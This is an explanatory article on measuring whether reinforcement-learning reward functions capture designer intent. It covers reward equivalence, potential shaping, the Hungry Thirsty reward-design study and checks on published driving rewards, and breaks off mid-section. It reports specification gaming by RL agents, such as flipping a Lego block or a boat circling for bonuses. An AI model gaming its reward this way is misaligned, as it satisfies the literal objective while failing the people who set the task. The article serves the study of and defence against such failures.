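# How to measure whether a reward function captures its designer's intent and not only task success

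## What it means for a reward function to capture intent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after every step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Engineers write reward functions to make a robot arm stack blocks or a simulated humanoid walk, and more recently language models write them too. Nothing else in the training objective describes the task. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing pieces of reward code, calls the reward "the sole task-specific signal".

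An error in the reward function therefore becomes an error in the behaviour, and the score may not reveal it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around 60 cases of agents that satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Testing for faults like this requires first deciding what a reward should agree with, and how closely.

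### A robot, a hallway and three rooms

A delivery robot can illustrate the basic terms. It starts at a dock, drives into a hallway, and then enters room A, B or C, where the run ends. The five places are the states, and the moves between them are the actions. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "from the hallway, always enter A". One run, such as dock to hallway to A, is a trajectory. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process.

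Suppose that the drive to the hallway pays 0 and that entering A, B or C pays 10, 6 or 1. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each later step shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$G=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

$s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action. With $\gamma=0.9$, the run to A has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The runs to B and C have returns of 5.4 and 0.9.

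The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the policy and the environment. A robot that tosses a coin between B and C has a value of 3.15. The policy with the highest value is optimal, and here that is "always enter A". The reward function also ranks every other policy, and a designer can disagree with any part of the ranking.

### Intent, metric, reference and training reward

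People often use "the objective" to mean four different things. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for methods that automatically write and revise reward code, gives an example with a robot arm and a cube.

The intent is what the designer wants, for example that a robot arm should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. Presumably the arm should also do this without thrashing about, though nobody wrote that down. The task-success metric is the score a benchmark gives the trained policy, such as 0.8 for eight successful holds in ten attempts. The reference reward is the hand-designed reward that comes with the benchmark. The training reward is the one the agent learns from, for example a sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding.

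Any two of these can disagree. In the same example, one policy's hold succeeds while the arm repeatedly jerks. The metric counts that run as a success, but a human rater gives it two out of five for naturalness. The reference reward can also be wrong, since the person who wrote it can make mistakes like anyone else. Agreement with it is evidence about the intent only so far as its author got the intent right.

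The designer may also observe more than the learning agent does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when a single number per step can represent a goal, allows for this difference by separating the designer, who has preferences, from the agent, which receives a signal meant to reflect them. For example, the designer may well mind if the delivery robot scrapes the door frames, but a reward computed from the robot's position alone cannot express that preference.

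### The reward design problem

Most work on automatic reward design does not try to match the intent at all. Its standard problem comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who took the idea from evolution. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and curiosity. So they kept two functions apart: a reward, which drives learning, and a fitness function, which scores how the agent's life went. In the notation of the *Bird's-Eye View* benchmark, the reward design problem is

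$$R^*\in\arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that comes out of training in environment $M$ under reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness of that policy. In words: try a reward, train an agent on it, score the agent, and keep the reward whose agent scored best.

Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment shows how much the best reward can differ from the fitness measure. They put food in one corner of a six-by-six grid and water in another. The agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a fixed value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The most literal kind, which was positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did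 very poorly. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of just 0.04.

The winning reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. The last two values are an odd description of what anyone wants, because they reward a fed agent more when it is thirsty. The function won anyway, probably because the agent was fed so rarely that those values hardly mattered.

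*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer journal article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, helps to explain the small negative numbers. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so a slightly negative reward makes every action it has tried look worse than untried ones, which leads it to explore. The reward therefore partly compensates for how one learning algorithm behaves. In the article's first experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one condition no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards still favoured opening boxes, so agents trained on it practised during that half and could already open boxes when food appeared.

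All of this follows from the formula, in which the reward appears only as an input to training, and not from a defect in the experiments. Two rewards tie if they produce agents that score equally well, even if one of them wrongly ranks every behaviour the agents never showed. Recent work states the problem the same way. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) seeks the reward whose trained agent has the highest fitness, based on metrics that a user supplies or the system sets automatically. *MLREF* (August 2026) does much the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers 14 published methods of this family and warns that a higher benchmark score does not by itself establish better alignment with the intended objective.

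The formula can be defended because designers have to deal with the agent's behaviour, not its reward code. Singh and his co-authors also averaged fitness over a range of environments, so a reward that led to bad behaviour in some of them would score lower. The formula would be a nearly complete measure of whether a reward captures intent if $F$ expressed the whole intent and the range covered every environment where the agent would work. But $F$ is often just a success rate, and the range is often a single simulated task.

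### Three standards of agreement

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives a simple example of a reward function that passes its test but is still wrong. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

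In the building with three rooms, the faulty reward would give 10 for A, 6 for C and 1 for B. As long as the door to A opens, nobody watching the robot could tell this reward from the right one. The usual way to judge a reward, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on it and examine the policy's behavior. Someone using that method here would accept the faulty reward.

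The weakest reasonable standard for agreement between a reward function and the user's reward is that both have exactly the same optimal policies in one given environment, and the faulty reward meets this standard.

A stricter standard requires the reward function to rank all policies in that environment in the same order as the user's reward. The faulty reward fails this standard because it ranks "always enter C" above "always enter B". An evaluator can find this fault without locking a door, by comparing these two policies, even though the robot would never choose either. The rest of the ordering matters even if the environment stays fixed, because practical algorithms do not always reach the optimum. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend preserving the whole order for that reason.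 For example, if a half-trained robot moves from B to C, the faulty reward counts the change as an improvement even though the user prefers B.

Under the strictest standard, two reward functions must order policies the same way in every environment with the same states and actions. If rooms B and C were blocked off during the comparison, every available policy would end in A or in none of the rooms. The two rewards would then order those policies identically, and their disagreement would appear only after B and C were reopened.

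Skalse and Abate (2024) state all three formally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If two rewards order all policies the same way, they also share their optimal policies. The converse does not hold in general. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment larger than one state with two actions, some pairs of rewards share their optimal policies but order the remaining policies differently.

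### Changes to a reward that do not matter

Two reward functions can look quite different as code but rank all policies identically, so a fair test has to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking. Numerical distance between rewards is therefore a poor measure. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart numerically, even though they rank all policies the same way. A reward with tiny values is also numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

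Positive scaling is the easy case. Doubling every reward doubles every return, and the order stays put.

Potential shaping takes more explaining. Designers often add small payments along the way, because an agent that gets nothing until the end learns slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such payments do no harm if they have a particular form. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

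$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added terms collapse:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the terms for the start state and the latest state remain. As a run continues forever, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks the later term to zero. If the run ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) specifies. That leaves only the potential of the start state, which no policy can influence.

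If the robot's dock has a potential of 2, the hallway 5 and the rooms 0, the reward for driving to the hallway becomes 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the reward for entering A becomes 10 − 5 = 5. The return of the run to A falls from 9 to 7, the run to B from 5.4 to 3.4, and the run to C from 0.9 to −1.1. Each return falls by exactly 2, the potential of the dock.

A bonus that isn't built from a potential can keep an agent from doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the agent received a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track, and the best policy became to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A bonus built from a potential could not have had that effect, because each loop returns the boat to the same potential. Gleave and colleagues recount the 1999 result that any added term other than potential shaping will change the optimal policies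 for some reward and some dynamics.

Adding the same number to every step is a special case of shaping when runs never end. When runs can end, the rule about final states excludes it, because the constant can change which behaviour is best. With a bonus of 2 per step, for example, a robot that can wait in the hallway forever has a return of 20 from there, against 12 for entering A. The potential terms also no longer cancel if the designer builds them with one discount $\gamma$ and trains with another. Each state along the way then leaves a residue that can change the order.

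The third harmless change is redistribution over next states, which applies when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose the door to B sticks, and a push opens it half the time. One reward gives 6 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut. Another gives 0 if it opens and 6 if it stays shut. Both give 3 on average for a push, so they order all policies identically in this building, although a designer would find the second one absurd. If someone then oils the hinge and the door opens nine times in ten, a push averages 5.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second.

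Skalse and Abate prove that, in a single environment, two rewards order all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. If the orderings must match in every environment, at a fixed discount, the rewards can differ only by scaling and shaping. Rewards that need to share only the best policy can differ far more, since one can lower the reward of inferior actions almost at will. But which changes preserve the best policy depends on the original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if a term leaves the best policies unchanged whatever reward it is added to, it must also preserve the whole ordering in that environment. The proof adds the term to a reward of zero, under which all policies are optimal. They must all stay optimal, so the term gives every policy the same expected return. Adding it to any other reward therefore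 shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount.

Because of redistribution, two rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. Redistribution places no limit on the rewards for impossible transitions, such as driving through a wall, and those rewards start to matter if a change to the environment, such as a new door, makes the transitions possible. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any reward, one can construct another that is equivalent under the old dynamics but has arbitrary expected rewards wherever the new dynamics differ. This is a worst case, and it requires a reward that depends on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action leaves nothing to redistribute.

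### What to compare a reward with

The standards assume there is a true reward to compare against, but nobody has one outside constructed tests. In a constructed test, the experimenter writes a reward, treats it as the true one, and checks how well some method recovers it. The comparison is exact, but the experimenter has stipulated the intent.

On an existing benchmark, the reference reward can stand in for the intended reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data. If neither is available, they propose comparing reward models produced by different methods or data and trusting the largest cluster, because several methods reached a similar result. This is reasonable, but methods that make the same mistake would also cluster.

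A person's rankings of behaviours come closer to the intent itself, but even flawless rankings of single runs can leave the ordering of policies open. Suppose someone ranks the run to A above the run to B, and B above C. Rewards of 10, 6 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do rewards of 10, 3 and 1. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5.5 on average in both cases, so B for certain is better than the toss under the first set of rewards but worse under the second. Policies in an uncertain world are gambles of this kind. Comparisons between gambles remove most of this ambiguity. According to Skalse and colleagues, they determine the reward except for its scale, a restricted form of shaping, and the values of transitions that the agent can never reach.

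Finally, a designer may have no full ordering in mind and only a list of things the agent must not do. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) uses the closest formal equivalent, a set of admissible policies. The designer looks for a reward close to the original that leads the agent to adopt a policy from this set, and the policy should still perform well under the original reward. Admissibility is a weak test, because if the only forbidden act is entering C, a reward that sends the robot to B even when A is open will pass.

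## Checking a written reward for the errors experts make

The easiest way to test a reward function is to read it before training anything on it. Readers find more mistakes if they know which ones people usually make. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recorded those mistakes in detail in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They trained agents on thousands of rewards to see how much a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm. Then they watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small task.

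Most designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward this way, 18 had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories. *RDA* (2026), a paper on a system in which an AI model writes and revises reward code, still describes manual design as "dominated by trial-and-error".

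### Hungry Thirsty

The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's food-and-water grid. As in the original, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the true metric is the number of steps without hunger. Walls block some moves. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 per step.

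A reward function is again a list of four numbers, which give the reward per step when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. Copying the metric directly gives [0, 0, 1, 1]. The reward can't depend on where the agent is, so a designer can only make mistakes in these four numbers.

### The same reward with different learners

Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values from −1 to 1. They discarded rewards that plainly made endless drinking the best behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each remaining reward for 2,000 runs with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from every action in every state. They repeated this with different discount factors and with different learning rates, which set how far one new experience shifts the estimates. They scored each reward by the number of steps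 without hunger over all of training, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour.

They then compared the rankings of the rewards with Kendall's tau, which is the share of reward pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
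| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.11 means that between 55% and 56% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. The results for some individual rewards changed greatly. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], 1,000 newly trained agents averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8, out of a possible 400,000.

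Changing the discount can change which policies are optimal, so some of the difference in rankings between discounts arises because the agents faced different problems. The learning-rate comparison avoids this confound because both sets of agents faced the same problem, and the rankings still barely agreed.

A second experiment varied the algorithm, using Q-learning and three methods based on neural networks (DDQN, A2C and PPO). It used 107 rewards that participants in the later study had written, all of which were correct at least in easy layouts. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, tau lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and none of these values differed significantly from zero. Tau was somewhat higher, at 0.25, for PPO and A2C, and the literal metric [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best reward for both.

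The most extreme case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, based on only ten trials each. In 30 further trials, the gap shrank but remained significant. The average was between about 95,000 and 183,000 for DDQN and at most about 59,000 for A2C. Noise of this size pushes rank correlations towards zero, so the true agreement between algorithms is probably somewhat higher than the measured taus.

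Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. Let $D_1$ be the combination of algorithm, settings and environment in which the designer tests rewards, and $D$ the wider range of combinations. Let $M(r,D)$ be the average true metric of agents trained on reward $r$ under $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

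$$M(r_1,D_1)>M(r_2,D_1)\quad\text{but}\quad M(r_1,D)<M(r_2,D)$$

A well-behaved agent is evidence about the combination of reward and learner. A designer who keeps whichever reward produces the best-behaved agent may therefore pick one that suits the learner over one that describes the task better.

### What thirty experts wrote

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and train the best agent they could while thinking aloud. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

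Food and water could be in any two different corners, and the reward was supposed to work in all 12 layouts. With food and water in the easier adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards (83%) were valid, meaning the best policy under the reward did as well on the true metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) were valid. On the larger grid, 4 of 12 were valid.

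Many participants had also discarded better rewards than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfit if some discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger under any of the three algorithms. By that measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfit. The criterion was fairly easy to meet, since 20,000 is 2% of the steps in training and a discarded reward had to win by that margin under only one algorithm. Averaging over the three algorithms instead gives 11 of 24. Some cases were clear, though. Participant P20 tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

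Nearly all the designers (97%) shaped the reward, adding rewards beyond the metric to guide learning. This was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. They had some reason to try shaping, though, since the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus and there was no prize for a correct reward.

The most common source of invalid rewards was setting the numbers by how good each state is, which 83% of participants did in the transcripts. P28, for example, gave the worst state −1 and the best state 1, and decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to one of the states in between. But an agent maximises the sum over a whole run, so the designer has to consider how long it can stay in each state and what it must go through to leave. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this. One of them, P23, warned that rewarding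 an agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water. P23's own reward still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues studied only this one domain, and they chose it partly because its true metric is known. In most real tasks, such a metric is hard to write down, so their method for counting errors would not carry over. The participants were mostly students with an hour for the task. A professional team would have more time, but its reward would usually contain many more than four numbers.

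### Why P25's agent stays at the water

Participant P25's reward shows how sensible judgements about states can produce a bad policy. P25 assigned 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1.0 to being both. This ranking of states is reasonable, since an agent that is hungry but not thirsty can at least go and eat. But according to Booth and colleagues, the optimal policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever.

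A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step is hungry but not thirsty, so it collects a reward of 0.3 per step. It could instead repeatedly walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, walk back hungry and thirsty, and drink. The estimate assumes that the agent never gets thirsty while drinking constantly or walking to the food, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a 0.1 chance of thirst per step, the agent eats ten times on average before walking back, becoming thirsty on the last.

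| Part of the cycle | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, 0.3 per step | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Nine meals without thirst, 1.0 each | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Tenth meal, when thirst returns | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, −1.0 per step | −3.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total reward | 6.85 | 2.65 |
| Steps | 17 | 29 |
| Reward per step | 0.40 | 0.09 |

These are the shortest and longest distances in the four-by-four grid. At 3 steps, the cycle earns more than 0.3 per step, so the agent should eat. At 9 steps, the agent loses as much reward on the walk back as it gains from the nine good meals, so it earns more by staying at the water. The true metric is higher for the cycle at both distances, because the agent is not hungry for 10 of every 17 steps at the shorter distance and 10 of every 29 at the longer one, while an agent that stays at the water is always hungry.

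The most generous assumption is that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way. If it can, and it then turns back, the cycle's reward per step falls to about 0.32 at the short distance and −0.08 at the long one. Eating is still better at 3 steps, but by so little that the discount factor can change the result. With discounting, the same calculation favours eating at a discount factor of 0.99 and staying at the water at 0.9. So P25 might have watched an agent do well in an easy layout and reasonably concluded that the reward was fine.

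Two of the four numbers cause most of the problem. The 0.3 rewards the agent for each step it waits, and the −1.0 penalizes it for each step of the trip home. Both numbers look reasonable until someone multiplies them by the number of steps.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends choosing rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If an agent in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken. If it gets 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, the return counts steps towards the goal, so the agent can increase it without limit by repeatedly stepping away and coming back. The second reward describes a different task, even though it sounds more helpful to the agent.

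### Solving the reward exactly

Booth and colleagues checked validity without relying on any of the four learning algorithms. Other designers can follow the same procedure if the environment is small and they know its dynamics:

1. List every layout in which the reward is supposed to work.
2. In each layout, find the best policy for the true metric by value iteration. This method starts from a guess at the value $V$ of every state and updates it repeatedly until the changes become tiny (below 0.01 in the study):

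$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

3. In the same layout, find the best policy for the written reward, using the discount factor its designer chose.
4. Run both policies for 100 episodes with the same random seed, and score both by the true metric.
5. Accept the reward for that layout if the scores match, and accept it for the task only if they match in every layout.

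In the formula, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Value iteration can get as close to the optimum as its user wants, so if the resulting policy stays at the water, the reward is the cause, and more training would only make the agent better at staying there.

The test compares only the best policies, which is the weakest of the three standards of agreement. Trying all 12 layouts partly makes up for this, since a fault in the trade-off between walking and eating shows up once the distance is long enough. Booth and colleagues see the failures in some layouts as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of the designer's intent instead of a full statement of it.

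A designer with no true metric can still carry out half of the procedure: compute the optimal policy for the reward exactly and look at what it does. P25 could have seen this way, without a metric, that an agent at the water never eats. But driving has far too many states for value iteration, so checking a driving reward requires tests that work on a few well-chosen trajectories.

### Eight checks from autonomous driving

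Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight such checks and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out.

| Check | How to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Find terms that guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, and ask what keeps them harmless |
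| Mismatched preferences | Compute the returns of two trajectories when people agree on which is better |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Find the gamble between success and disaster that is worth the same as doing nothing |
| Learnable loopholes | Look for recurring bad behaviour in trained policies, and compute whether it pays |
| Missing outcomes | List what matters in the task, and look for each item in the reward |
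| Redundant terms | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Ask whether the designer tuned the reward to make one agent learn better |
| Incomplete description | Look for the full reward, the discount, the length of a step and the conditions that end a run |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault, but failing one of the last four is only a warning to look more closely.

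Thirteen of the 19 papers shaped their rewards. One penalised every lane change, for instance, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a reason to think it safe, such as a proof that it was potential-based shaping. Only one discussed a bad effect of shaping. Its simulated racing cars took worse lines because the reward drew them to the centre of the track.

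Checking a reward function against people's preferences takes only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, is one of the seven. It pays 1 for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, 2 if the car is entirely on the sidewalk and 2 if it is entirely in the wrong lane. On an assumed one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, with the car ending up in the wrong lane, the crash earns

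$$500+0.05\times 60-0.00002-2\approx 501$$

and the parked car earns 0. To reverse the order, the penalty for collision damage would have to be about 25 million times larger. Like P25, the designers may well have thought the signs were right, with progress positive and collisions negative, and never added up a whole drive.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car higher, so the evaluators asked how much risk those rewards would accept. Suppose a car succeeds with probability $p$ and crashes otherwise. At some value of $p$, setting off is worth exactly as much as staying put. Writing $G$ for the return, that point satisfies

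$$G_{\text{idle}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time ran out, and −10.1 for a crash. Trying to cross has the same expected return as waiting when the probability of success is $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.83. A car that crashes on about one crossing in six therefore scores as well as one that never enters the intersection. Assuming a crossing is 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

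The other reward was the strictest of the nine, yet it tolerated one collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times as often as the evaluators' estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine rewards, one of which came from a racing game, demanded safer driving than that group's. The distances are rough because the evaluators had to assume many of the route lengths, but those assumptions would have to be very far off to eliminate a 2,000-fold difference.

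A heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled driving policy to stay parked, so a designer may think a lenient reward is needed for it to learn at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a better policy. Alternatively, the designer can decide the true penalty first, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. Both approaches preserve the acceptable level of risk set by the true reward, and any leniency is temporary.

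To check for loopholes, the evaluator takes a run with some undesirable behaviour, edits it just enough to remove that behaviour, and computes the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The published driving rewards had no blatant loopholes, perhaps because designers had noticed and patched them during trial and error, which all eight research groups that described their design process had used. So trial and error may well remove failures that are easy to see, but a reward that ranks crashing above parking can go unnoticed as long as the trained car seldom crashes.

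Knox and colleagues approve of changing a reward after watching an agent if the designer is tuning a shaping term kept separate from the true reward, or if the agent's behaviour has taught the designer something about what the task requires. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing two rewards, one that states the problem and one that helps the algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues add that plotting the returns from both rewards during training can expose overfitting to the shaping.

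Checking for missing and redundant terms mainly requires careful reading. If a reward includes progress but not comfort, a violent ride scores the same as a smooth one that makes equal progress. Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count the same damage twice.

Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions. These details can change which behavior scores highest. Knox calculates that with steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its original value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. A bonus for arriving after a ten-minute drive therefore counts for almost nothing. Algorithms can also alter rewards. If an algorithm clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 becomes the same size as an arrival bonus of 1.

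Finding these faults is much easier than writing a reward without them. When Knox and colleagues tried to design a term for progress, their first idea was the share of the route completed. This measure gives the same expected score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues much prefer the second. Setting the weights is also hard, because minutes, injuries and fuel have no common unit. They suggest converting everything to money. There is precedent for this, since the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

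### A design process meant to avoid these errors

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) responds to these findings with a process meant to be usable by people without training in reinforcement learning. Knox is also an author of the studies of driving and of Hungry Thirsty. The process starts from a description of the task in ordinary language and has three steps.

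First, the designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until the answer is something valued for itself, which is a fundamental objective. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds. These steps are meant to keep out terms that reward a technique, such as staying in the centre of the lane.

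The designer next chooses which measurements to keep, because some cost more than others and many overlap. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and gives every measurement a cost. A measurement is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose hard braking is the only cause of brake wear, and hard braking and cabin noise together cause discomfort. If measuring braking costs 1, noise 2, wear 3 and discomfort 5, then selecting braking and noise covers everything for 3. An algorithm can find the lowest-cost selection quickly even in a large graph, because the problem is equivalent to the well-known problem of finding the maximum flow through a network.

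The last step sets the weights. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen measurements, and a person compares pairs of invented trips. With two terms, say minutes saved and comfort, only the ratio of the weights matters. The first question might be whether saving ten minutes is worth losing ten points of comfort. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of ratios, and the next question cuts what is left near its middle. With $n$ terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to

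$$n\log\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where $R$ is the size of the initial range of weights and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. Asking for ten times the precision therefore adds the same number of questions each time.

Shi and Knox's method also guarantees that the answers never conflict. Every question divides the set of weights that fit all the earlier answers, so some weights always fit the next answer as well. But consistent answers can still be wrong. If someone misreads a question, their answer can rule out the weights that express their real preferences, and no later answer will contradict the mistake, because the method never asks a question whose answer is already determined by earlier ones. Asking some redundant questions would help catch such mistakes but would make the interview longer.

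The first two steps also depend on judgement. In the driving example, Shi and Knox use peak acceleration and jerk as proxies for collisions. Braking hard to avoid a child raises both, so an agent with this reward is penalized for preventing a collision. The second step can replace an outcome with its causes, which is safe only if the graph includes every cause that matters and the weighted sum captures how the causes combine. Otherwise, the step reintroduces terms that reward a technique. The written reward would still need the checks on preferences and risk.

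Shi and Knox report no experiments. The closest evidence is in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which tests a related method. Language models propose a small set of measurable features, and the method then learns their weights from comparisons between imagined trajectories. In the tests, these comparisons came either from a constructed true reward or from a language model that had read a description of the goals.

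The method's success was measured with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a rank correlation between how two rewards order the same trajectories. In one insulin-dosing task, where a language model made the comparisons from a realistic description, the method scored 0.85. Rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. In one traffic task, writing the reward directly did better.

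No person made the comparisons in these tests. Some of the imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, such as a pandemic with hardly any restrictions and hardly any infections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a study with domain experts is still needed to find out whether people can judge such cases sensibly.

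## Comparing the reward's rankings with a person's

The checks on driving rewards relied on preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring a parked car to a crashed one. Most of what a designer wants is less obvious, and an evaluator has to ask about it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe a way to do this that requires neither a true reward nor a policy trained on the reward under test:

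1. Gather trajectories that show clearly different behaviours, including bad ones.
2. Show them to a person in pairs, and record which one the person prefers or whether the two are equally good.
3. Compute the return of each trajectory under the reward, using the discount factor planned for training.
4. Count the pairs in which the person preferred the trajectory with the higher return.

The person can be the designer, or an expert in the task who knows good behaviour on sight but couldn't write a reward function.

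### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and her co-authors turn the counts into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau, called tau-b, that allows for ties:

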